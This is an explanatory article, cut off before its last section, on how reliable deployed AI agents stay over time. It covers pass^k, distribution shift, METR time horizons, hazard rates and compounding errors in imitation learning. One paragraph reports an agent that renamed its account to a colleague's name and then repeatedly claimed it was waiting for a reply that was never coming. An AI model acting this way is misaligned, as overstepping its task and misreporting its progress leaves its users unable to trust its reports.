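# How Reliable a Deployed AI System Can Stay: Drift, Unplanned Cases and Compounding Errors

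## What it means for a deployed system to stay reliable

A deployed AI system is reliable to the extent that it keeps working correctly after release, over months of use and in conditions its developers only partly foresaw. Reliability has become a practical concern particularly for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps using software tools. Users tend to hand agents whole tasks and check few of the steps. Is there a maximum success rate that such a system can sustain? If so, what determines it, and how accurately can it be estimated before release?

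*Delegated system* here means the AI system together with its tools, its memory and whoever checks its work, given a defined range of tasks to do on someone's behalf. The definition includes more than the model because the other parts also affect reliability. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, a preprint from the University of Texas at Austin, argue that an agent's stored notes keep changing after release even if the model doesn't, so reliability is a property of the whole system. The parts can also fail in combination when no single part has visibly broken. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe an assistant for maintenance staff that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, and the technician follows it and takes the wrong action.

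### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company has an agent that pays 1,000 supplier invoices a day, each in 20 steps. The steps include opening the e-mail, reading the amount, finding the purchase order and the supplier's bank details, releasing the payment and booking it. On its first day, the agent pays 980 of the 1,000 invoices correctly. These numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic easy, with one percentage point of reliability equal to ten invoices a day.

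An invoice counts as correctly paid if the right amount reaches the right account, once and on time, and nothing else in the company's books changes. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) applied a similar standard in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, a preprint written partly at Microsoft. They ran agents on 507 simulated business workflows, such as refunds and booking changes, and passed a run only if every check on the final state of the records held. A run failed if it made an unwanted extra change or missed a required one.

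### From capability to sustained reliability

*Capability* is the ability to do a task at all. Testers often measure it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. *Day-one accuracy*, or pass@1, is the share of single attempts that succeed at release. Most published scores measure day-one accuracy, and according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), they too often rest on a single run.

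Consistency over repeated attempts needs its own measure. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed one, *pass^k*, in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents. It is the probability that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If task i has success probability pᵢ, pass^k is the average of pᵢ^k. To estimate it, one runs each task n times, counts the successes c, and computes C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. For a task with 8 successes in 10 runs, pass^2 is 28/45, or 62%, while pass@2, the probability that at least one of two attempts succeeds, is 44/45, or 98%.

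Pass^k raises each task's success rate to the kth power before averaging across tasks, so it depends on how failures are distributed among them. Take two invoice agents that both succeed in 90% of single attempts. The first has a 90% chance of success on every invoice, so its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 43%. The second always pays the same 90% of invoices correctly and always fails on the rest, so its pass^8 is 90%. If each invoice gets one attempt, both agents make the same number of wrong payments on average. But the second agent's owner can learn which invoices go wrong and give them to a clerk, while the first agent's owner can't because any invoice may fail.

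Li and colleagues ran every task 20 times, and their results show both patterns in part. Claude Opus 5 reached 66.50% on single attempts and 47.53% on pass^20. If it had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, its pass^20 would have been about 0.03%, so its failures must be heavily concentrated in certain tasks. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model with public weights, has more scattered failures. It reached 51.70% on single attempts, 89.35% for at least one success in 20, and 10.93% on pass^20. The pass^20 figures probably overstate the models' reliability somewhat. If pass^20 counted only tasks passed in all 20 runs, each score would correspond to a whole number of the 507 tasks, but the preprint's 17.60% for another model, Kimi-K3, does not. Li and colleagues seem to have raised each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power and averaged the results, so that a task passed in 19 runs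 out of 20 adds 0.36 instead of nothing.

Even a perfect pass^k describes a system at only one moment, because it comes from repeating the same task under the same conditions. Over months of use, both the tasks and the conditions change. The invoice agent may pay a given invoice correctly 20 times out of 20 in January, then misread every invoice from that supplier after the layout changes in March. *Sustained reliability* is the share of tasks done correctly over a long period of use. If the number of tasks is the same each day, it equals the average of the daily success rates. This is close to the older engineering sense of reliability. NIST, the US standards institute, uses a definition from an international standard in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) that ties reliability to a given time interval and given conditions. Benchmark scores are usually reported without either. A system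 can also do well on some of the four quantities and poorly on others. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), who score agents on twelve metrics in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, hold that a highly capable system can be unreliable and a less capable one very reliable within its range.

### What the word "ceiling" covers

The *reliability ceiling* of a delegated system is the highest reliability it can sustain under a stated regime of upkeep, such as no upkeep at all, monthly retraining, or a clerk who reviews every tenth payment. The *error floor* is the same limit expressed as an error rate, which is one minus the ceiling. "Ceiling" is also used more loosely for four limits with different causes, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

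If nobody maintains a system, its reliability may keep declining instead of holding at one level. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, trained four standard kinds of prediction model on 32 datasets about weather, hospital delays, flights and share prices, then tested them on data from later and later dates. The models lost quality with age in 91% of the 128 pairings of model and dataset, even though the researchers had picked datasets without abrupt changes. These models predict a single number and are far simpler than agents, so the 91% figure does not carry over to agents. But for any system in decline, including an agent, sustained reliability is undefined until someone specifies the period, and a short period will usually make the system look more reliable.

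With regular upkeep, reliability fluctuates around a steady average instead of continuing to decline. Suppose that changes in the world cause the system to get one more invoice in a thousand wrong each day, and that retraining every 20 days repairs all of the damage. Wrong payments then rise from 20 a day to 39, drop back to 20, and start rising again. Sustained reliability averages about 97%. More frequent retraining would raise it towards 98% but no further, because in this example retraining only undoes the damage since release.

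When the inputs do not determine the answer, any predictor will make some errors. Statisticians call this *irreducible error*. For a yes-or-no question, let η(x) be the probability that the right answer is yes, given x, the information available to the system. The best guess is the more likely answer, which is wrong with probability min(η(x), 1 − η(x)). The average of that quantity over all cases is the lowest error rate any predictor can reach. Suppose a supplier has two branches with separate bank accounts, its invoices do not name the branch, and 70% of them come from the larger one. The best guess is always the larger branch, which is wrong 30% of the time. If 20 such invoices arrive each day, even the best possible model will send about six payments a day to the wrong account. The minimum error rate depends on the inputs, so it is lower for an agent that can write to the supplier and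 ask which branch sent an invoice.

Test designers usually remove ambiguous cases. While building τ-bench, Yao and colleagues saw that a simulated customer with no specified payment method might answer differently from run to run, producing different final records. They rewrote the instructions until only one outcome was possible. Li and colleagues removed tasks with ambiguous goals. Both decisions are reasonable for a test that needs an answer key, but they mean a perfect score on either benchmark would not show that a perfect rate is achievable in deployment, where ambiguous cases remain.

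The remaining limit is the highest level of reliability that testing could demonstrate. As *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out, an agent that passes every trial gets an estimated standard error of zero, yet its true success rate need not be 100%. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% would process 300 test invoices in a row without a mistake about one time in twenty, since 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05. At the customary 95% confidence, a perfect run of 300 therefore rules out only failure rates above about 1%. The agent may well be more reliable than that, but it could still make ten wrong payments a day.

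A ceiling applies to a stated range of tasks and a stated way of maintaining the system. Scores vary widely by type of business. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 80.71% of attempts at retail tasks and 49.95% of attempts at travel bookings, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 68.62% in retail and 8.30% in car insurance. A company can therefore raise the ceiling just by giving its agent fewer kinds of work. Maintenance matters too, because Pan and colleagues hold that evidence of reliability is valid only while the model, the documents it draws on and its tools stay materially the same. On that view, a company that switches to a newer model has to retest at least whatever the change affects.

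They also insist on defining failure, and the definition can change the reliability figure considerably. Pan and colleagues would count a system as successful when it recognises that its reasoning lacks support and passes the case to a person. That seems right, but an agent that passed every invoice to a person would then score 100%, so reports of the success rate also have to give the share of cases the system handled itself.

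### Three ways in which the cases change

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases on which developers trained or tested a model and the cases it receives in use. If x is the input and y is the right answer, P(x) describes how often each input occurs, and P(y | x) is the distribution of right answers for a given input. *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026), a position paper, gives formal conditions for shifts in both. Statisticians also recognise a shift in P(y), the frequency of the outcomes.

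A shift in the inputs changes their distribution, P(x), but not the right answer for each input. This happens when a speech recogniser trained mostly on recordings of young city dwellers is used in a care home, where the voices are different but the words have the same meanings.

The frequency of outcomes, P(y), can change while each outcome looks the same as before. For example, a larger share of patients who see a doctor for a cough have influenza in January than in July. Influenza has the same symptoms in both months, but a model with the July proportions built in will miss cases in January.

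When the relation between inputs and correct answers shifts, P(y | x) changes. For example, if the government raises the sales tax, an invoice that was correct last month would be wrong this month, even if every character is the same.

The January case also changes P(y | x), because by Bayes' rule P(y | x) is proportional to P(x | y) · P(y). But re-estimating how common influenza is fixes it, whereas the tax change requires a new rule. A shift in the inputs does not harm a rule that is right for every possible input, and it makes an imperfect model less accurate only if more cases now fall where the model was weak. A change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs can make even a flawless rule wrong overnight, while the incoming invoices look normal.

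### Fault, error and failure

Engineers of dependable computers have fixed terms for the stages in which a single task goes wrong. The 2004 paper *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a *failure* as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An *error* is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the known or supposed cause of an error. Faults can lie dormant for years, and many errors never become failures because they don't affect the service the system delivers.

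In the invoice example, a reading tool might treat every full stop in a number as a decimal sign. This fault stays dormant as long as all the suppliers are British. When a German supplier bills "1.250" euros, meaning one thousand two hundred and fifty, the fault causes an error, and the agent's notes now contain the amount 1.25. The error becomes a failure if the supplier receives only 1.25 euros. A later step can prevent this by comparing the amount with the purchase order and correcting it.

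Avižienis and colleagues distinguish a system's own tolerance of faults from maintenance, which needs someone or something outside the system. They add that a repair counts as tolerance if the system's boundary is drawn to include the repairer. A delegated system includes whoever checks its work, so a clerk who stops the payment of 1.25 euros has kept an error from becoming a failure. If the clerk finds the error only when the supplier complains a week later, it has already become a failure.

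An agent's errors are often false statements in the text it works from. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a preprint by Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy it and start a server. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. In the terms above, the decision to rename the account was the fault, the false premise that Alex had received the question was an error, and the failure was a run that ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied. Resetting the agent to an earlier state would not have restored the account's original name, just as it would not reverse a payment already sent.

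## How the chance of failure grows with the length of a task

A single misread amount can spoil an invoice, and each further step gives the agent another chance to make such a mistake. The simplest way to estimate the effect is to assume that a task has N steps, that every step has to go right, and that the agent gets each one right with the same probability p, whatever happened before. The probabilities then multiply, so the whole task succeeds with probability p^N. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete 82% of 20-step tasks and slightly less than half of 69-step tasks (0.99^69 is 0.4998).

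If the invoice agent makes an error in 0.2% of its steps, it makes at least one error on 3.9% of its invoices (1 − 0.998^20), or 39 invoices a day. Yet on its first day the agent makes only 20 wrong payments, so in the other 19 cases either the error was harmless or a later step or a clerk corrected it in time.

Some steps are riskier than others. The *hazard* of a step is the chance of failing at that step if all earlier steps succeeded. If hᵢ is the hazard of step i, the chance of completing the task is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_N). The steps need not be independent, because each hazard is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. The formula assumes only that a failure is final. The simple p^N is the case in which every hazard equals 1 − p.

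The chance of success on a very long task depends on how the hazard changes from step to step. If the hazard never drops below a fixed positive level, the chance of success shrinks exponentially towards zero. But if the hazard of step i is 1/(i + 1)², which gives 25% at the first step, 11% at the second and 6% at the third, the chance of success levels off at one half, and an agent that survives the opening steps is unlikely to fail later.

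### LeCun's argument and the replies to it

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the simple formula in lectures from 2023 onwards to argue that language models have a basic defect. These models are *autoregressive*, meaning they write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on the earlier ones. LeCun assumed that every token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and that later tokens cannot correct the error. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With e at 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. He concluded that only a major redesign of the models could fix this.

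Critics reply that the risk of error is neither independent nor equal across tokens. A model that has understood a problem will probably get the next hundred tokens right, while one that has misunderstood it may get many of them wrong. When errors cluster like this, more answers are error-free. If a thousand-token answer contains one wrong token on average and the errors are scattered at random, about 37% of answers contain none. If the same number of errors comes in clumps of ten, about 90% of answers contain none.

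Many tokens also make no difference to whether an answer is right. An agent can write "the total is 1,250 euros" or "the sum comes to 1,250 euros". If only 20 tokens out of 1,000 decide the answer, and each of those has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the answer is right 98% of the time. And an agent that notices a wrong total can correct it, whereas in the formula every error is final.

These replies are objections to the value of e, not to the arithmetic. The formula applies only if e is the rate of errors that matter and go uncorrected, and LeCun did not derive such a rate from the way the models work. If that rate did have a positive minimum, the chance of success would decay exponentially for any agent, including a human. Settling the argument therefore requires measuring how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

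### Time horizons and half-lives

Much of the dispute about that measurement concerns data from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In March 2025 Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR published results on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. They measured each task's length by how long people took to do it, gave the same tasks to AI agents, and fitted a curve of each agent's success rate against the logarithm of human time. An agent's 50% *time horizon* is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. This is human working time, and the agent may need far less. The curve has the log-logistic form S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls.

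Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes (Ord, 2025, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*). The leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months.

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simpler explanation of the same data. If an agent that has not yet failed is equally likely to fail in each further minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need, its success rate falls exponentially with the task's length, and the 50% horizon is a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Exponential curves fitted the METR data about as well as the log-logistic ones, with one adjustable number instead of two. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks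 consist of many subtasks, all of which have to succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

The success rate of the people in the data fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant hazard would predict 6%. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing a failed subtask, or that the human curve may combine people of different ability, which would flatten it even if each person had a constant hazard. In a footnote, he added that combining easy and hard tasks could flatten an AI agent's curve in the same way.

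### Why high reliability is the difficult part

If the hazard is constant, the horizon for success probability p is the 50% horizon multiplied by ln(p)/ln(0.5). An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours therefore has an 80% horizon of 5.2 hours, a 90% horizon of 2.4 hours, a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes and a 99.9% horizon of 83 seconds. For short tasks, the chance of failure is nearly proportional to length, so making failure ten times less likely requires tasks about a tenth as long.

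The company can't shorten the invoices, so to get from 20 wrong payments a day to two, it would need an agent whose half-life on this work is about ten times as long. If the half-life doubles every seven months, that would take roughly two years, which matches Ord's rule of thumb for each additional nine of reliability. The estimate assumes that invoice work improves at the same pace as METR's tasks and that the hazard is constant.

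Ord soon gave up the second assumption. Early in 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted the METR data with a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), a standard tool for studying lifetimes in which s sets the scale. The hazard is constant if κ equals 1 and declines with time if κ is less than 1. Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every model, clustering around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. In February, Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* as evidence that an agent's risk of failure falls as it gets further into a task.

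If the hazard declines over the course of a task but the 50% horizon stays the same, an agent is more reliable on very long tasks and less reliable on short ones, because more of the risk falls at the start. With κ at 0.6, the agent with the 16-hour horizon would have a 99% horizon of about 50 seconds instead of 14 minutes. The choice of curve matters just as much. Ord reports that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the log-logistic value, although the log-logistic curve fits the observed results only slightly better. He therefore called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

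### Why a horizon curve cannot reveal a declining hazard

Inferring a declining hazard from these curves is flawed, as Zhao (2026) explained in November in a single-author preprint, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. A survival curve follows one group over time, but a horizon curve compares different tasks, each observed only at its own length. Researchers who study human mortality have long known about this kind of problem. Zhao states that AI assistants did much of the derivation and that he checked the proofs himself.

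Suppose that, at every length, half of the tasks are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. Each task has a constant hazard. On one-hour tasks, the agent succeeds at 93% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, or 72% overall. On ten-hour tasks, it succeeds at 50% of the easy ones and almost none of the hard ones, or 25% overall. Treating the overall success rate as that of a typical task gives a hazard that falls from 0.38 per hour at the start to 0.07 per hour by the tenth hour. This calculated hazard falls, even though each task's hazard is constant, because nearly all of the successes at ten hours come from easy tasks.

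Zhao proves that this can happen with the exact curves in dispute. A mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce any log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less and any Weibull curve with κ of 1 or less. He then lets the hazard within each task change as well. In his model, task i succeeds with probability exp(−Zᵢ(t/s)^k), where Zᵢ is how difficult the task is for its length. The hazard within a task falls if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1 and rises if k is above 1. Given a suitable mix of difficulties, any k of at least β can produce a log-logistic curve with slope β. A curve with β of 0.8 therefore fits a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises. More data of the same kind would not distinguish these cases, because all three give the same curve.

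The 80% and 50% horizons give a quick check on β. On a log-logistic curve, β is at most 1 exactly when the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's published horizons are 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, almost on that boundary, so they are compatible with a constant hazard in every task.

### What repeated runs of the same task add

METR ran most tasks several times with each model, and Zhao uses these repetitions to recover some of the missing information. If one run of a task succeeds with probability exp(−Zᵢ(t/s)^k) and the runs are independent, two runs both succeed with probability exp(−2Zᵢ(t/s)^k), which equals exp(−Zᵢ(2^(1/k) × t/s)^k). So two successes in a row on tasks of length t are as likely as one success on tasks 2^(1/k) times as long. On a length axis where each unit is a doubling, the curve for two successes (pass^2) is the single-run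 curve shifted by 1/k.

The mixture of easy and hard tasks confirms this. On average, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 56% of the time, the same rate as a single run of a two-hour task. The matching length is twice the original, which correctly gives k = 1. It would have been 1.4 hours with k = 2 and four hours with k = 0.5.

The size of the shift depends on how often repeated runs agree. If every task were either always or never solved, a second run would change nothing and the shift would be zero. METR's data are partway to that extreme. Zhao reports that Drew Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Li and colleagues' results for Claude Opus 5 also suggest that repeated runs tend to agree, since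 its failures were heavily concentrated in certain tasks.

Zhao applied the test to METR's two public releases, an older one with 170 tasks and a newer one with 228. In his main analyses, no model's 95% interval for 1/k was entirely above 1, so he found no evidence of a hazard that declines within tasks. For the five strongest models in the older release, the intervals were entirely below 1, which indicates a rising hazard. The result was less stable in the newer release, where nine of the ten strongest models had intervals below 1 when he used all tasks, but none did when he kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people.

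The method needs several assumptions that the data can't confirm. Runs of the same task must be independent once the task's difficulty is fixed. If a faulty server makes runs fail together, their results match more often than difficulty alone would explain, and the test tends to show a rising hazard that isn't there. Zhao guards against this by comparing runs from different batches, at least an hour apart, but a fault that persists across batches would still distort the result. The mix of easy and hard tasks must also be the same at every length. And a two-hour task must behave like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. METR never observed the same task at two lengths, so nobody can test this assumption with its data.

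The estimates suggest that at least one assumption fails. For GPT-5, the comparison across batches gives a 1/k of 0.30 in the older release, or a k of about 3.3. Doubling the length of a task would then multiply the accumulated hazard by almost ten. In the newer release, the factor is a little under five. Such a steep rise is hard to explain by anything that happens to an agent during its work, and an effect of that kind should not vary so much with the choice of tasks. It seems more likely that METR's longer tasks are also harder per minute of human time. Zhao allows for this explanation and concludes that only experiments with the same task at several lengths can distinguish the two explanations.

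### Experiments that vary the length

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026), a single-author preprint on nine mostly older or small models, reports one such experiment. In its most agent-like test, a model had to follow a hidden chain of nodes, looking up each node to find the next, so a longer chain meant more steps of the same task. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with chains of two and four steps, in 87% of attempts with eight steps, and in 13% with sixteen. If the hazard were constant, 87% at eight steps would imply 76% at sixteen, so this model's hazard seems to rise along the chain. The published scores are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 attempts at each length, but the gap between 76% and 13% is too wide to be chance.

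The preprint's own conclusions need more caution. Mittal reports that exponential decay was the best of three candidate shapes in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, and gives an average reliability of 0.61 per step. The preprint projects 42% success on eight-step tasks from this, but 0.61^8 is about 2%, so the projection can't come from the stated formula. Mittal also infers a rising hazard from a drop in the share of correct steps, from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last third. But that share includes steps after the first error, so if errors are rarely undone, it would fall even under a constant hazard as more runs go wrong.

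Khanal, Tao and Zhou ran a much larger experiment, varying length across different tasks, in *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a preprint from Northern Kentucky University. They tested ten models with publicly available weights on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks into four equal groups by the estimated time a person would need and collected 23,392 runs, repeating each task three times under each of two control programs. They conclude that reliability falls faster than p^N predicts, and attribute this to errors that make further errors more likely.

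Their averages do not support this conclusion. To calculate the p^N prediction, Khanal and colleagues treat medium tasks as twice as long as short ones and long tasks as four times as long. The table applies these multiples to the average score on short tasks and also uses a multiple of eight for the longest group.

| Human time | Assumed length | p^N prediction | Observed average |
|---|---|---|---|
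| Up to 5 minutes | 1 | | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 2 | 58.2% | 59.8% |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 4 | 33.9% | 50.5% |
| 120 minutes or more | 8 | 11.5% | 52.1% |

Success falls about as fast as predicted at first, then much more slowly, and it rises slightly for the longest tasks. The assumed multiples are also very generous to the claim. A task of two hours is at least 24 times as long as one of five minutes, and 0.763^24 is 0.15%. (The ten individual scores for short tasks average 75.9%, not 76.3%, but this changes little.)

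Averaging over strong and weak models can mislead in the same way as averaging over easy and hard tasks, so the individual scores matter too. Six of the ten models do score below the prediction on medium-length tasks, one of them by a fraction of a point. Only two score below it on long tasks, and none on the longest. Khanal and colleagues base their claim mainly on Qwen3 30B on long tasks and Mistral Nemo on medium ones, which are among the clearest cases in its favour.

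The share of runs in which GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on the longest. Khanal and colleagues see this as a further sign that errors lead to more errors, but a failure so early can't result from a long build-up of mistakes. A simpler explanation is that long tasks are harder than short ones from the start.

The study does provide good evidence that the time a task takes people is a poor guide to how many chances an agent has to fail. Some document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight actions from an agent, against 15 to 25 for software tasks of similar length. On a scale that gives credit for finished subtasks, the average score for software work fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while the average for document work fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Khanal and colleagues also stopped runs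 after a fixed number of steps, which they give as 50 in one passage and 70 in another, so some long software tasks may have failed only because the agent ran out of steps.

### Measured horizons and their margins of error

Horizons have grown a great deal since Claude 3.7 Sonnet and have become harder to measure. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that by April 2026 METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours for 50% success, twice its figure for GPT-5.2, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, which left too few failures to establish an upper limit. In January, METR (2026) had stated that it had measured how long people took on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

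In Zhao's refit of METR's data, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 11 hours, and the slope of the curve implies an 80% horizon of only about 68 minutes. For GPT-5.2, the same calculation gives 17 hours and a little over two hours. A constant hazard would make the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, but it is about a tenth for Claude Opus 4.6 and an eighth for GPT-5.2. Extending the curves to 99% gives horizons of about 20 seconds for Claude Opus 4.6 and one minute for GPT-5.2, but these figures depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. Even the 50% figures are uncertain, since Zhao's analysis ranks GPT-5.2 above Claude Opus 4.6 and METR's ranked it well below.

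The human times are another source of error. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons with different treatments of these times. METR averages only the successful human attempts. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the estimated growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon.

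Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian compared 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the systems. Progress from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

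In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at work that calls for judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu treat METR's trend as a measured result, not a law, and leave open whether any general theory can predict reliability over such tasks.

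Figures from everyday work are lower than the benchmark horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, and 35% of those lasting four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a commentary from November 2026, cites company data of this kind to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's figures are its own estimates and its tasks differ from METR's in more than their messiness.

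The drop from 46% to 35% is also smaller than a constant hazard would produce. With a constant hazard, doubling the length would have squared the success rate, to about 21%. A likely reason is that the tasks involved different kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. An average over such different tasks falls more slowly than an exponential curve even if each kind has a constant hazard.

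## How one error leads to the next, and what recovery changes

Plotting an agent's success rate against task length does not show whether its mistakes cause further mistakes. Suppose the invoice agent opens the wrong purchase order in its fourth step, so the amounts no longer match. A model trained on correctly completed work has rarely seen such a mismatch, and it may make a second mistake while trying to explain it. Or it may make no further mistakes, and the first error carries through to the payment. In both cases, the harm depends on whether the agent notices the error and undoes it in time.

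### Learning from an expert who stays on course

Robotics researchers ran into this problem long before there were language agents. In *imitation learning*, a model learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings of the expert at work. The simplest version, *behaviour cloning*, trains the model to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. The recordings only cover situations that the expert's good decisions led to. Once the model acts alone, its own mistakes can lead to situations it never saw in training. For example, one bad turn of the wheel can take a car to the edge of the road, where the expert never was.

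Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that a model that errs with probability ε in the situations an expert meets can make up to T²ε mistakes on average over T steps on its own. In the worst case, every step after the first mistake also goes wrong. A first mistake at step one then makes T steps wrong, a first mistake at step two makes T − 1 wrong, and so on. Multiplying each count by ε and adding them up gives roughly εT²/2. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the average total would be εT. For an invoice that takes 20 steps, with an ε of 0.2%, that is 0.04 mistakes, while the T²ε bound is 0.8.

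*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that the number of errors can grow with the square of the length. It cites an example that behaves like a chain of yes-or-no answers, each worked out from the one before. After one slip, every answer is wrong until a second slip reverses the error. With a 1% chance of a slip at each step, the paper's formula gives an average of 0.52 wrong answers in a chain of 10 and 28.7 in a chain of 100, so a chain ten times as long has about 55 times as many wrong answers.

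One remedy for compounding errors, *DAgger* (short for Dataset Aggregation), trains the model on the situations its own actions lead to. The model first learns from recordings of an expert and then attempts the task. The expert labels each situation the model reached with the right action. These examples join the training data, the model learns from the whole collection, and the cycle repeats. After enough rounds, the model's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most about uTε, which grows only linearly with the number of steps, T. The error rate in the model's own situations is ε, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total penalty if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

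The guarantee depends heavily on u. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is. But corrective training can't teach a model to recover from a mistake that even the expert couldn't fix. If one wrong action can spoil everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again.

### What later theory has changed

Plain imitation does better than the quadratic bound suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed models trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model more heavily the less probability it gives to the expert's action. They bounded the chance that the model departs from the expert anywhere in a run, rather than adding up a risk for each step. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, this chance is at most proportional to log|Π|/n,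 where n is the number of recorded runs and |Π| is the number of different policies the model could have learned. Task length does not appear in this bound, and a departure can at worst ruin the whole run, so the expected shortfall from the expert's performance grows at most linearly with length.

The result requires that the model be able to copy the expert exactly and use the same parameters at every step. If the expert acts partly at random, quadratic growth is unavoidable in general. Under the same conditions, Foster and colleagues prove that DAgger-style training cannot do better than plain imitation without further assumptions. They still think that its practical benefits are probably real and that existing theory is too coarse to explain them.

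Errors can grow much faster when actions are continuous, such as a steering angle or a gripper's force. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that they can grow exponentially with task length even when the underlying prediction problem is ordinary, and that longer recordings do not help. According to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), the growth can reach 2^H over H steps for a model that sees only the current state. If the model commits to k actions at a time and copies the expert well over each group, the bound falls to about (k + 1)^(H/k). For 20 steps in groups of five, that is 6⁴, or 1,296, instead of about a million. A model that predicts the expert's actions from earlier states gets the same reduction while still choosing a new action at every step.

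Worst cases are a poor guide to typical ones. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that compounding errors mattered in robot experiments, but usually much less than the fact that human experts use memory that the robot's model did not have. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes compounding as more benign when actions are discrete, as they are for language agents, which choose among a finite set of tokens. Developers also train these agents by rewarding success, which is not imitation. The theory shows that errors can compound under stated conditions, but whether they do in language models has to be tested by experiment.

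### Errors planted in a model's history

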